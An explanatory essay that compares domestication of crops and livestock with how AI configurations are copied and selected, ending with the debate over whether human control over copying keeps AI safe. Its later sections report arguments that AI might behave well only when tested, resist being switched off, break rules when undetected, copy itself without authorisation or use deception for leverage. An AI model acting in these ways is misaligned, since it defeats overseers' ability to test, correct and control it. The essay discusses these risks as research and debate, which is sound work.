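People may still have had a good reason to start farming. Suppose a family's best wild food brings in 2,500 kilocalories an hour and its worst brings in 800, while barley on a well-watered patch would bring in 1,000. The family gains by growing barley instead of gathering its worst wild food, but would lose by giving up its best. Bowles's estimates are consistent with growing a few crops alongside foraging, as many societies did for a very long time. But the estimates make it hard to see why anyone would choose to depend entirely on crops.

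His explanation is that farming groups outgrew the others. Farmers moved around less, which made children easier to raise, and larger groups could arm themselves and take their neighbours' land. The ratio rule from the dairy herd also applies to groups. If there is one farmer for every ten foragers, and farming groups grow by 0.1 percent a year while foraging groups stay the same size, there will be about fifteen farmers for every forager after 5,000 years, even if no forager takes up farming. A way of life can spread like this whether or not people prefer it.

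### Height, teeth and measles

Hunger and illness in childhood stunt growth, so archaeologists use adult height as a rough measure of childhood health. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declining height in 14 analyses from several continents. The paper also lists regions where height stayed level or rose after people took up farming.

Early farmers in much of Europe were migrants who may have had different genes for height, so their shorter skeletons don't prove worse health. To account for this, *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) used bones and DNA from the same 167 ancient Europeans to compare each person's height with the height predicted from their genes. Relative to these predictions, people of the Neolithic, the first farming period, were 3.82 cm shorter than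 the foragers who came before them.

This result is uncertain. When the researchers also adjusted for ancestry across the whole genome, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The genetic scores also predicted height poorly. In an earlier version of the study, with 160 people, Marciniak and colleagues found that the scores accounted for only about 4 percent of the differences in height.

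Farming may not have started the decline, either. Stock and Wells (2023), in *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*, report that people in many regions became smaller before they took up farming. In the central Mediterranean, the 383 skeletons in *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* show that height declined over a long period, fell faster from around 9,000 years ago, and was lowest around 6,500 years ago. Farming could have made an existing decline worse there.

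Europeans later regained the lost height, but slowly. By the Iron Age, people were 3.27 cm taller than in the Neolithic, after accounting for genetic differences in height. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016), a study of 407 skeletons from central and southeast Europe, describes a recovery that lasted some 6,000 years.

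The evidence from teeth is clearer. Bacteria in the mouth turn carbohydrates into acid, and cereals supply plenty of starch. *A Healthier Smile in the Past?* (Nicklisch, Oelze and colleagues, 2022) found decay in 43 of 63 adults from three early farming sites in central Germany, affecting about 10 percent of their teeth. Decay is very rare among foragers of the Pleistocene, which ended shortly before farming began, according to *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution*. Sugar later did far more damage than cereals had. A review cited in *Investigation of the presence of Non-carious cervical lesions (NCCLs)* found decay in up to 95 percent of people and 60 percent of teeth in early modern Europe.

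Livestock brought new infections. Measles most likely developed from the cattle disease rinderpest, according to Lord and colleagues. Until vaccines arrived, it infected nearly every child, killing some and leaving others with lasting damage to their immune systems. Domesticated cattle thus changed human life profoundly, although breeders did not select for this effect and the cattle did not benefit from it.

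### Genes for milk and starch

Livestock also changed human genes. The best example is lactase persistence, the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, into adulthood. Most people lose this ability during childhood, but some inherit a variant that keeps the enzyme lactase switched on. Stock and Wells describe strong selection for one such variant in northern Europe over the last 4,000 years, only about 160 generations.

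People were keeping cattle, goats and sheep by about 10,000 years ago, long before this variant spread. They probably made most of the milk into cheese or yoghurt, which contain less lactose. The variant may have spread because people who could drink fresh milk were more likely to survive famine or disease. Herding peoples in Africa, Arabia and South Asia acquired the same ability through other mutations, so the link between the trait and milk use is unlikely to be a coincidence.

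In parts of Europe where crops were hard to establish, people grew larger at about the time lactase persistence spread. If milk was the cause, as Stock and Wells suggest, livestock helped undo some of the harm the change to farming had done to people's growth. People are also taller on average in countries that consume more milk, but those countries tend to be richer and healthier, so the comparison is weak evidence that milk makes people taller.

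The starch evidence is much less convincing. People carry different numbers of copies of the gene for amylase, an enzyme that breaks down starch, and some researchers proposed that extra copies spread because farmers ate more cereals. Lord and colleagues point out that other work dates the selection to hundreds of thousands of years before farming, which would mean people were already adapted to starch when they began growing cereals.

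There is good evidence that livestock changed some human genes, but even lactase persistence does not prove coevolution in the strict sense, which requires each species to evolve in response to evolution in the other. Cattle changed through human breeding and people through drinking milk, but geneticists would also need evidence that the genetic change in people caused further genetic change in cattle, or the reverse. Human generations are so long that any selection since domestication began is hard to detect.

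### Grain and the tax collector

Cereals may have changed politics even more than bodies. In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James C. Scott argues that the early states depended on cereals because officials could easily monitor, count, store and carry off the harvest. The food historian Rachel Laudan criticises the book in the Breakthrough Institute's *With the Grain*, but she accepts this argument. She notes that an adult can live on about two pounds of grain a day, compared with ten or more pounds of wet roots, so grain is far easier to move to a city.

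The economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali (2022) tested a similar idea in *The Origin of the State*. They argue that the rise of a ruling class depended on how easily someone could seize the crop, and not, as the usual theory holds, on farming producing a surplus to support that class. Cereals ripen all at once and farmers have to store them, so a lord knows when and where to take his share. Cassava is harder to seize because growers can leave it in the ground until they need it, and it rots soon after they dig it up. Using several data sets that span millennia, they found that growing cereals led to more hierarchy but found no similar effect for more productive land.

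Cereal farming alone did not make societies unequal, at least not quickly. Bowles says in the Conversable Economist's *Interview with Samuel Bowles* (2024) that the first farmers were about as equal in wealth as foragers, judging by their houses, stores and graves. Inequality rose sharply only after four or five thousand years of farming. He links the rise to the ox-drawn plough, which he calls the robot of its time because it replaced labour. Bowles and Fochesato suggest that a strongly egalitarian culture kept inequality low until new farming technology made property more valuable and early states concentrated power.

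A farmer under such a state might prefer to grow roots but have to sow wheat, because the ruler wants tax in grain. As with the dairy's fat requirement, someone other than the farmer sets the standard. Wheat's properties made this kind of rule profitable, but people imposed it, and a different ruler could tax a different crop.

Scott argues that the early states taxed and enslaved people, and that many of their subjects did exhausting work and had poor health. Laudan thinks he understates the drudgery. Grinding enough flour by hand to feed one adult for a day took an hour, so she estimates that one working adult in five spent five hours a day grinding. She still concludes that grain was worth it, because people found ways to reduce the labour and no other food could have supported the same progress. Water mills cut the share of people who ground flour to between one in 100 and one in 1,000.

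She also thinks that Scott and Harari make foraging look too easy. The picture of leisured foragers relies heavily on the anthropologist Richard Lee, who reported that the !Kung of southern Africa worked only 12 to 19 hours a week for their food. Lee had left out the time they spent carrying, heating and cracking nuts, and he later conceded that counting that time made their working week much longer.

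Laudan is right that many people eventually gained from grain, including most people alive today. But most of the gains she lists came thousands of years after farming began, so they don't show that the first farmers were better off. Her criticism of Lee also doesn't apply to Bowles's comparison, because Bowles counts processing time.

### Why farmers could not go back

The claim that crops dictated human choices depends on whether people could stop growing them. In a hypothetical valley with enough wild food for 100 people, some families start sowing barley on a wet patch by the river. They eat a little better, a few more of their children survive, and the population grows by 0.1 percent a year. Each generation is about 2.5 percent larger than the last, so nobody notices, but after 1,100 years the valley has 300 people.

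By the time a valley has 300 people living on farming, fields cover the land where the best wild plants grew, and hunters have thinned out the game. Few people still know which roots are safe to eat or where to find them in a dry year. If everyone went back to foraging, the valley would feed 100 people at most, and the other 200 would have to leave or starve. Later generations can't return to foraging, even though no generation decided to give it up for good.

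Weisdorf (2008), in *Why did the First Farmers Toil?*, turns this into a simple economic model. It begins with two formulas:

food obtained per person = B × hours^α ÷ population^(1 − α)

food needed per person = resting needs + β × hours

B is the productivity of foraging or farming, and β is the extra food a person burns for each hour of work. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so as the population grows on a fixed amount of land, each person gets less for the same hours. If α is one half, quadrupling the population halves what each person gets.

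People in the model raise more children when they have more surplus food. If B doubles, the surplus increases and the population grows. With α at one half, the population can quadruple before the food obtained per hour of work falls back to its original level, at which point the whole improvement has gone into supporting more people.

Farming also requires a fixed amount of work, because farmers must clear, plant and weed before they can harvest anything. If that takes five hours a week and α is still one half, the working week in the model becomes ten hours longer than it was before farming. Five of these hours are the fixed work, and people spend the other five obtaining the food they burn while doing it. They produce more food per person than foragers did, but they burn the extra food doing the extra work.

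Weisdorf calls the result an irreversible trap and compares it to a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. Each family gains by raising another child when it can, but the extra children crowd the valley. No family can fix this by having fewer children, because its neighbours' children will still fill the land. The manager of the furniture firm is in a similar position when she would prefer a slower sales agent but her competitors have already cut their prices.

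The trap depends on human reproduction as much as on barley. The model assumes that people want as many surviving children as possible and value leisure only after that. If the people of a valley agreed to keep their population at 100, they could grow some barley, work less and still be able to stop growing it. But they might lose their land if a neighbouring valley of 300 people wanted it.

The evidence for the model is indirect. It accounts for dense farming populations and hard work, but Weisdorf built it to do that. His view that opportunity rather than need drew people into farming is also hard to test with the surviving evidence. He argues that crowding could not have made farming worthwhile in the first place, because it lowers the returns from both farming and foraging.

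### Places where people stopped growing cereals

In *Archaeogenomic insights into the adaptation of plants to the human environment*, Allaby, Kistler and colleagues (2015) describe a repeated pattern in which farming spread into a new environment and soon collapsed. They suspect that the crops were partly responsible. Wheat and barley flower once the days reach a certain length, which happens earlier in the year further north, so the plants flowered before they could produce well-filled grain. The crops had to adapt quickly, and crop populations under such strong selection may have had little capacity to cope with a run of bad seasons as well.

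Britain is the best-known case. In *Did Neolithic farming fail?* (2012), Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller argue that cereal growing arrived there around 4000 BC, but that from about 3300 BC people lived mainly by herding. They returned to cereals on a large scale only around 1500 BC, about 1,800 years later.

This shows that people who take up cereals can later give them up, but it is consistent with the lock-in, because the population of Britain fell at about the same time. A valley of 300 farmers has too many people to return to foraging, but it could return if disease or bad harvests reduced them to 80. The British also kept their livestock, and relied on them more after giving up cereals.

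Some people also avoided the trap by living outside the grain states. Foragers, herders and growers of root crops lived alongside those states for thousands of years, and according to the Breakthrough Institute essay, they nearly disappeared only in the last few hundred.

Farmers who depended on wheat could still choose which kind to grow. The first domesticated wheats were hulled, with a tough casing around each grain that people had to remove after threshing. In Anatolia and northern Syria, farmers replaced them during the Early Bronze Age with free-threshing wheats, whose grains come out of the casing easily. Farmers in the Aegean mostly kept growing hulled wheats until the Iron Age, probably because hulled wheats resist pests and tolerate poor soil better, as Fuks and Marom explain.

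Pollan makes a similar point about ornamental plants. In an interview, *Evolution of plants as explained in Michael Pollan's new book*, he says that many garden plants cannot live outside a garden and are in trouble as soon as fashions change. This counts against his larger argument, because a plant that dies out when people lose interest in it has little control over them.

The success of cereals therefore mainly limited people's choice of whether to grow cereals at all, and only while populations stayed large. The choice among cereals narrowed much later, when hulled wheats sold for less in commercial markets and farmers gave them up almost everywhere except in a few mountain regions.

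## How AI configurations are copied and who chooses among them

Developers, owners and users all help choose among AI configurations, much as farmers, rulers and buyers helped choose which wheat to grow. Users do so by deciding which configurations to keep using.

### One round of copying

A round of selection begins when a developer trains several versions of a language model. The versions may differ in their training data, network design or the human feedback that shapes their answers. The developer tests them and releases one or two.

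*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) compares the constant changes in a model's weights during training to an organism's development rather than to evolution. Selection acts on finished models, which developers keep, modify or abandon. A model can leave descendants through fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, or through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an older one's outputs. Early training rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text, but developers keep the models that score well on benchmarks and that customers like, so a model could be excellent at prediction and still leave no descendants.

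If the furniture firm rents its model from a developer, it usually can't change the weights, so it varies the rest of the configuration. Unlike a calf, which doesn't inherit what its mother learned, copies of the winning sales agent inherit everything, including whatever the winner stored about customers during its trial month. Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) classes the inheritance of learned improvements as Lamarckian evolution, after the naturalist who thought animals passed on traits they acquired during life. It uses "Darwinian" only for selection among variants that already exist. In a third kind, agent-directed evolution, AI agents decide where to look for improvements. An obedient agent could do this too, if the firm asked it to write the next ten versions of itself.

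Customers choose last. They never see the configuration, but if they abandon their chats with one version, the firm runs fewer copies of it.

Developers, owners and users all judge an AI mostly by what it does. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) call this "phenotypic" evaluation in *Reply to Boudry*, borrowing from biology, where a phenotype is an organism's observable traits. They warn that it makes rare catastrophic failures hard to test for. Suppose a sales agent makes a ruinous promise in one conversation out of 100,000. A trial of 3,000 conversations has a 97 percent chance of missing the fault. If the firm runs a thousand copies that each handle 100 conversations a day, it can expect one such promise every day.

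Each party can choose only from what the previous one kept. If the developer trained a version that readily tells people they don't need a new desk, but dropped it because it scored slightly lower on a benchmark, the firm's manager can't choose it and probably never learns that it existed.

Measuring fitness requires counting copies, and AI copies are harder to count than cattle. One set of weights on one machine can serve many conversations at once, and a firm can start a copy and delete it a minute later. Botanists have a similar problem counting quaking aspens, because hundreds of trunks may grow from one root system. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2009) explains in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* that some biologists regard such a grove as a single individual that has grown. A thousand identical AI sales agents could likewise be regarded as one individual that has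 grown.

Measuring fitness by computing time avoids having to decide whether a configuration reproduced or merely grew. If machines spend 200 hours this month running copies of a configuration and 300 hours next month, its fitness is 1.5. But a configuration that learns to do the same work on half the hardware will seem to have lost fitness. The measure can also swing wildly, because a large population of copies can vanish on the day a job ends. OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematics problem in September 2026, according to Lo and Zhao.

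### Family trees of open models

The best evidence that AI models form lineages comes from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models there. Many records name the model's parent, so the researchers could draw family trees, some nearly 40 generations deep.

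Some variants leave more descendants than others. One family tree starts with a language model from IBM and contains 146 descendants. The IBM model had 18 children, but only two of these had children of their own. Most of the other 16 were compressed versions, which people seldom develop further.

Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance by comparing the models' labels, such as the licence, the languages and the main task. Models from the same family shared more labels than random pairs did. Surprisingly, two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

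Random changes would produce the opposite pattern, with siblings less like each other than like their parent. Suppose a parent model has 100 traits, and 10 change at random in each of two children. Each child still shares 90 traits with the parent, but the children share only about 81 with each other because both have changed. If the same 10 traits change in the same way in both children, they share all 100 with each other and still only 90 with the parent. Laufer and colleagues conclude that people tend to change models in the same direction.

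Those directions are easy to see in individual traits. The licence changed in 15 percent of 320,065 cases of inheritance, and the main task changed in 23 percent of parent-child pairs. Multilingual models gave rise to English-only ones, and documentation shrank by about half from parent to child. Licences became more permissive, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. A condition that a developer attaches to a model can disappear within a generation, so the original developer doesn't control everything that later models inherit.

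The study has serious limits. Labels are a poor substitute for weights, since two models with identical labels can behave very differently. About 30 percent of the derived models have documentation that mentions automatic generation, so siblings may look alike partly because the same software described them. The trees include only recorded links and leave out closed models, which the public can't download.

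The size of a model family also doesn't show how widely it is used. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts downloads from Hugging Face and attributes 21 percent of them to fine-tuned models, 16 percent to models with continued general training and 4 percent to compressed ones. Only 7 percent went to models two or more steps away from an original, so the deepest branches of the family trees account for little of the copying. Downloads are only a rough guide to computing time, however.

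### What happens when engineers remove a part

A second study, *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026), compares changes to AI designs with mutations. Engineers often test a design by removing one component and measuring how performance changes, which they call an ablation. Spiro gathered 935 ablations from 161 publications, and the main analysis covers the 568 in which engineers removed a component completely. Performance got worse in 68 percent of these, stayed about the same in 19 percent and improved in 13 percent.

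In the organisms Spiro used for comparison, between 1 and 6 percent of mutations are beneficial. Spiro attributes the higher figure for AI to foresight, because engineers test changes they think might help, while mutations arise regardless of whether they help. The spread of effects was otherwise similar, with many small effects and a few very harmful ones.

The 13 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. Spiro collected 140 of the experiments by hand and used a language model to extract the other 795 from papers. All the removals that improved performance came from the extracted set. Spiro attributes this to the language model including cases where engineers replaced one part with another, although the figure is supposed to cover only removals. Spiro also had to reconstruct the spread of mutation effects for most of the organisms from published summaries.

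Even if the numbers are right, they may be weak evidence about evolution. Spiro acknowledges that removing random parts from a Boeing 737 might give a similar pattern, because most parts of any well-designed machine do something useful. The study offers other parallels, including 14 design features that at least three research groups invented independently. But researchers read each other's papers, so those inventions may not have been fully independent.

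More importantly, Spiro treats benchmark performance as fitness, but a design can score well and attract no users, while one that scores slightly worse runs on millions of machines because it is cheap. The Hugging Face study is better evidence for selection, despite its crude labels, because it at least records which models had descendants.

### How closely AI copying resembles natural selection

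The furniture firm's sales agents meet Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. Cows, viruses and arguably pop songs meet them too, which is why Godfrey-Smith prefers to grade such processes. He treats each feature of a process as a dimension of what he calls a Darwinian space, with textbook cases of natural selection in one corner and marginal cases further away.

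Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) discuss five of the dimensions in a set of reviews with the same title as the book. The first is how faithfully offspring copy their parents. AI scores extremely high on this because an owner can copy a configuration's files exactly and use software to check the result. Cells also copy DNA very accurately, making at most about one error per ten billion base pairs after repairs, a figure Boudry and Friederich quote in *The Selfish Machine*. But perfect copying produces no new variants, so AI scores lower on the second dimension, the supply of variation, unless people or their agents keep making changes.

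The third dimension is competition. Two sales agents in the same firm compete directly because each enquiry goes to one or the other, while a sales agent and a program that reads X-rays compete for little except computing power.

The fourth is smoothness, meaning that small changes to an individual usually have small effects on its success. Without it, a population can stop improving because every small change makes its members less successful. Spiro's data give weak support for smoothness. When engineers only adjusted a setting, performance stayed about the same in 32 percent of cases, compared with 19 percent when they removed a whole component.

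The fifth dimension is how far success depends on an individual's own features. AI may score lower here than livestock do. Suppose an office software company makes one writing assistant the default for 50 million customers. The assistant is copied widely mainly because of the company's reach, and a worse one would have been copied nearly as much.

AI also differs from the textbook cases in that people borrow freely between lineages, so a useful tool or design can move into an unrelated system. They use foresight too when they make new variants and choose among them, which is why Boudry and Friederich place AI far from the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution.

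Distance from that corner doesn't settle who controls the outcome. Dalla Riva points out that borrowing and skilled engineering can simply speed up the search for whatever the environment already rewards. A firm that uses foresight to find the best-selling agent in a week reaches the same result as one that finds it by trial and error in a year. Foresight changes the direction of selection only when someone uses it to change the standard by which agents are chosen. Dalla Riva also warns that the commercial market may not satisfy the assumptions behind simple models of selection, because an AI model's success can depend on which others are in use and the tasks keep changing.

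Obedient AI stays within what Müller and colleagues call a "breeder" setting, where people control the copying, rather than an open "ecosystem". Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but want regulators to have measurable thresholds. Such thresholds will probably be somewhat arbitrary, because AI can move along one dimension of a Darwinian space without moving along the others.

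Livestock are also in a breeder setting, but the practical differences are large.

| | Livestock | AI configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Generation time | About two years from a cow's birth to her first calf | Minutes to copy, though training a new model can take months |
| Cost of one more copy | Feed, housing and care until the animal matures | Very little for the files, plus computing time to run them |
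| Fidelity | Each parent passes on a shuffled half of its genes | Exact at first, but copies diverge if they store new memories |
| Mixing of lineages | Mostly through mating within a species | People borrow tools, instructions and designs widely, but seldom merge the weights of two models |
| Restoring an old version | Partly possible with frozen semen or embryos | Exact if someone kept every file and can still run it |
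| Dependence on people | For feed and usually for mates, though some populations can turn feral | For chips, electricity and repairs, and for the decision to copy |

Some crops resemble AI more closely than cattle do. Godfrey-Smith notes that every Red Delicious apple tree descends from one tree in Iowa without sexual reproduction. Even these trees gradually diverge, because cells in different branches acquire different mutations.

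Whether an owner can restore an old version often depends on the developer. If the furniture firm rents its model, it can save everything except the weights, and when the developer withdraws that model, the firm has to run its old instructions on a new one. The result may behave quite differently from the agent the manager wanted back.

Dependence on people doesn't by itself exclude AI from evolution. Godfrey-Smith calls things that need someone else's machinery to reproduce, such as viruses, "scaffolded" reproducers, and therefore considers them less clearly Darwinian. In the 2011 reviews, the biologist David Queller replies that cowbirds need other species to raise their young and still evolve. This seems right for AI too. A configuration that can't copy itself can still become more common because people copy it.

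### Configurations, their parts and the firms that run them

A configuration can pass through many owners without changing. The furniture firm could sell its agent to a rival, which could license it to a hundred shops, and every shop would have the original files. The manager's judgement about what makes a good sales agent is harder to pass on intact. When she explains it to her successor, he remembers some of it and disagrees with the rest. If each handover preserved 90 percent of her standards, only about 35 percent would remain after ten.

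This difference makes the configuration a candidate for the unit of selection, the thing whose features explain what spreads. Selection can build up changes only in something that lasts for many rounds, as configurations do. An owner's preferences may not last that long, because they may change with every new manager.

But a feature can last without being the reason the agent spread. A typing error in the agent's instructions, for example, would be copied just as exactly. The manager's judgement can also last if she turns her standards into an automatic test. Her successors can copy the test as exactly as they copy the agent, and they may keep using it to choose which versions to copy long after everyone has forgotten why she chose it.

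The unit of selection may also be smaller than a whole configuration. Queller describes how a good gene can disappear because it is linked to a bad one. In a species without sex, all the genes are inherited together, so one important gene can determine whether the rest spread. A mediocre set of instructions can likewise spread because it came with an excellent model. Once firms start copying good instructions from one agent into others, the instructions can succeed or fail independently of the model they came with.

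The unit of selection may also be larger than a single agent. Godfrey-Smith describes a model in which two types of organism each make a useful chemical, even though making it puts them at a disadvantage. Each type helps only the other, yet both can spread because they live side by side. Likewise, a sales agent and a delivery-planning agent might spread only because each makes the other worth running. Some writers extend the idea to units made up of both people and AI.

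Identifying the unit of selection also does not show who benefits. The philosopher Daniel Dennett considers the question of who benefits central to all evolutionary thinking, but Godfrey-Smith disagrees and does not think every trait that spreads needs a hidden beneficiary. A configuration could therefore be the unit of selection without benefiting from being copied.

Comparing the same agents across owners would help show whether an agent's use grows because of its configuration or because of the firm running it. Suppose two firms each run the same two sales agents for a year. If the first agent's computing time triples in both firms while the second's stays level, the difference between the configurations explains the growth. If both agents' computing time triples in one firm and stays level in the other, the cause is the firm, which may simply have better products. The Hugging Face records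 can't support this comparison because they show which model descends from which, but not who runs each one or for how many hours. Developers that rent out closed models probably have much of that information about their own customers.

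## Whether control over copying keeps people in charge

People make nearly all the decisions about which AI configurations to copy. Researchers disagree about whether this keeps AI under human control, the way a farmer controls a herd by choosing which animals to breed, or whether competition shapes AI in much the same way no matter who approves the copies.

### Competition and selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

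In the technical sense used here, an AI is selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it has any intentions. Hendrycks compares such an AI to the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. An AI that automates a task and leaves someone without a job is often selfish in this sense.

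Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The two agents usually behave alike, but when a profitable illegal opportunity comes up, only the rival's agent takes it, so the rival grows and other firms copy its agent. Hendrycks expects a similar advantage for AI that is hard to switch off. If a firm has to cut costs, it will drop a system nobody depends on before one that runs its daily operations.

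People could try to select against such traits, but Hendrycks doubts that they would succeed. Volkswagen fitted its cars with software that changed how the engine ran during emissions tests, so the cars passed without having clean engines. An AI could likewise behave well only while someone is testing it. A developer that bred a more restrained AI might also lose customers to one that hadn't. Once many other systems depend on an AI, replacing it may be as hard as shutting down the internet to build a more secure one.

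In an appendix, Hendrycks explains why he doesn't separate artificial from natural selection. People formally in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices reflect competition more than their own values. On this view, he writes, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

He allows that selection could be weak if AI adapted slowly, if there were few different agents or if they competed little, and that global coordination could stop it. So his conclusion depends on the conditions in which people develop AI. It also requires those conditions to reward selfishness, which is the claim his critics dispute.

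### AI as a domesticated species

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection. They argue that Hendrycks draws conclusions from this broad sense of natural selection that hold only for a narrower one, in which nobody guides the process. The evidence that selection makes animals selfish comes mostly from the wild, so it is a poor guide to a population whose breeders choose which individuals reproduce.

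Their own argument begins with a common test of domestication, whether people control reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so by this test cats are only partly domesticated. AI easily meets the test because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, exists because people chose to develop it, not because GPT-4 outcompeted other models in the wild.

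The next premise is that the traits of a domesticated population follow the wishes of its breeders. People killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. People who wanted fighting dogs bred those instead. Since developers, customers and regulators mostly want AI to be helpful and harmless, Boudry and Friederich expect selection to favour these traits even in a ruthless market.

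They warn that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. If an army bred AI weapons for lethality, people would fully control the weapons' reproduction, but the weapons would still be lethal. Some dogs bred for aggression are dangerous even to their owners.

Boudry and Friederich also consider the idea that a domesticated species manipulates its breeders, for example that the genes of cocker spaniels trick people into copying them by producing floppy ears and soft fur. They call this description gratuitous rather than false, because it adds nothing to the observation that people find spaniels cute. Either description implies that there would be fewer spaniels if breeders came to prefer pointed ears. They argue that talk of selfish genes is useful mainly where no agent with intentions is doing the selecting.

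Weeds show that this rule is too simple. A farmer who weeds her wheat field knows what she wants and does the selecting herself, but she still ends up with weeds that look like wheat. To predict this, we need to know which plants she overlooks as well as what she wants. Breeders' wishes explain a population only to the extent that breeders can detect a trait and act on what they find.

### Why flying became safer

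Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a market can produce results none of its firms intended, but they argue that competition has not made other risky technologies more dangerous. Airlines compete hard for passengers, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, so airlines publicise their records and investigate accidents thoroughly. Neglecting safety can also ruin an airline. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failings, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

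Early critics of nuclear power similarly expected the race to build cheap reactors to erode safety. Nuclear power now has one of the lowest death rates per unit of energy of any source, even counting accidents and waste. Engineers' estimates of how often a reactor core will be damaged have also improved over the decades.

These cases refute the idea that competition always erodes safety, and Hendrycks notes that technologies can become safer in competitive markets. But they don't show that control over production makes a technology safe. People controlled aircraft production both when flying was dangerous and after it became safe, so control can't explain the improvement. Flying became safer because engineers learned more, and because passengers, regulators and courts raised the standard that aircraft had to meet. Boudry and Friederich also give regulation and liability some of the credit.

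They also name two ways AI differs from aircraft and reactors. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while AI has so many uses that nobody can list in advance all the ways it might fail. Engineers also understand how a reactor works much better than what happens inside a large neural network. Boudry and Friederich don't think either difference would make AI selfish, but they accept that both could make it harder to regulate.

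The two cases also differ in who bears the harm and how visible it is. A plane crash kills the airline's own customers and makes the news. If the furniture firm's sales agent talks people into desks they don't need, each customer loses a little money and most never find out. Buyers can push a market towards safety only when they can see which products are unsafe, and they have little reason to do so when the harm falls on someone else.

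### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels introduced the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings in a *PNAS* paper on "evolvable AI". In the paper's abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, breeders both set the standard of fitness and control reproduction.

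Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give Tierra as an early example of an ecosystem. It was a simulated world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and then parasites of those parasites. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry agrees that Tierra was an ecosystem, though a safely enclosed one, but disagrees about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that write modified versions of themselves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think it is becoming more like an ecosystem. Boudry points out that an agent's chance of leaving descendants depends largely on its scores on two sets of programming tasks that people chose. That makes the system a breeding programme, even though the agents write the variations.

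The paper's main objection to the domestication argument is that developers select AI for cognitive ability, and so may be "closing the very gap that enables human control", a phrase Boudry quotes. Breeders select traits such as the colour of a sheep's coat or the size of a maize cob, which have no effect on whether people can control the organism's reproduction.

The contrast is real but overstated, because people have also bred animals for traits that affect control. Belyaev selected his foxes only for tameness, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* says that thousands of years of breeding made livestock easier to control. Developers can likewise select for obedience along with intelligence, but they may face a harder trade-off than livestock breeders did if the abilities that make an AI useful also make it harder to supervise.

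Boudry responds that developers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs now far outplay every grandmaster without having become any harder to control. This is good evidence that skill doesn't automatically bring a desire for power. It is weaker evidence about control in general, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI sales agent may be able to send emails and spend money.

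The authors also object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Anyone can copy and modify an open model, so many people with different aims select among its descendants. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped crop varieties without any central plan, and dog owners who wanted different things produced very different dogs. If anything, he argues, having a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one type.

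Whether control over copying keeps people in charge depends on whether the owners who choose which AI to copy want different things. The family trees of open models suggest that separate owners often change models in the same direction. Sheep breeders also act separately, and they have made many breeds less diverse.

Müller and colleagues recommend that people keep absolute, centralised control over AI reproduction, according to the HUN-REN Centre. They argue that anything less than perfect control favours AI that can get around it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. In July 2026, replying to Boudry's letter to *PNAS* summarising his objections, they added that AI systems had already copied themselves without authorisation and could use deception to gain leverage over people. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but thinks current AI is still thoroughly domesticated.

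The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle and argue that governments should plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that blocking a useful technology also does harm, and blames the principle for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuels burned in place of nuclear power. But he accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment.

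### Faults that tests miss

Müller and colleagues' warning about rare failures applies even if no AI escapes or deceives anyone. Boudry concedes that judging an AI only by its behaviour is "not without risk", but answers that breeders have always worked this way. For thousands of years people bred dogs by appearance and behaviour, without knowing anything about genes.

The comparison with dogs understates how widely and quickly a fault can spread in AI. A dog could pass on a hidden fault only through its litters, so owners had time to notice. The furniture firm can put a thousand identical sales agents to work on the same afternoon. It would first have to test the agent in about 300,000 conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000.

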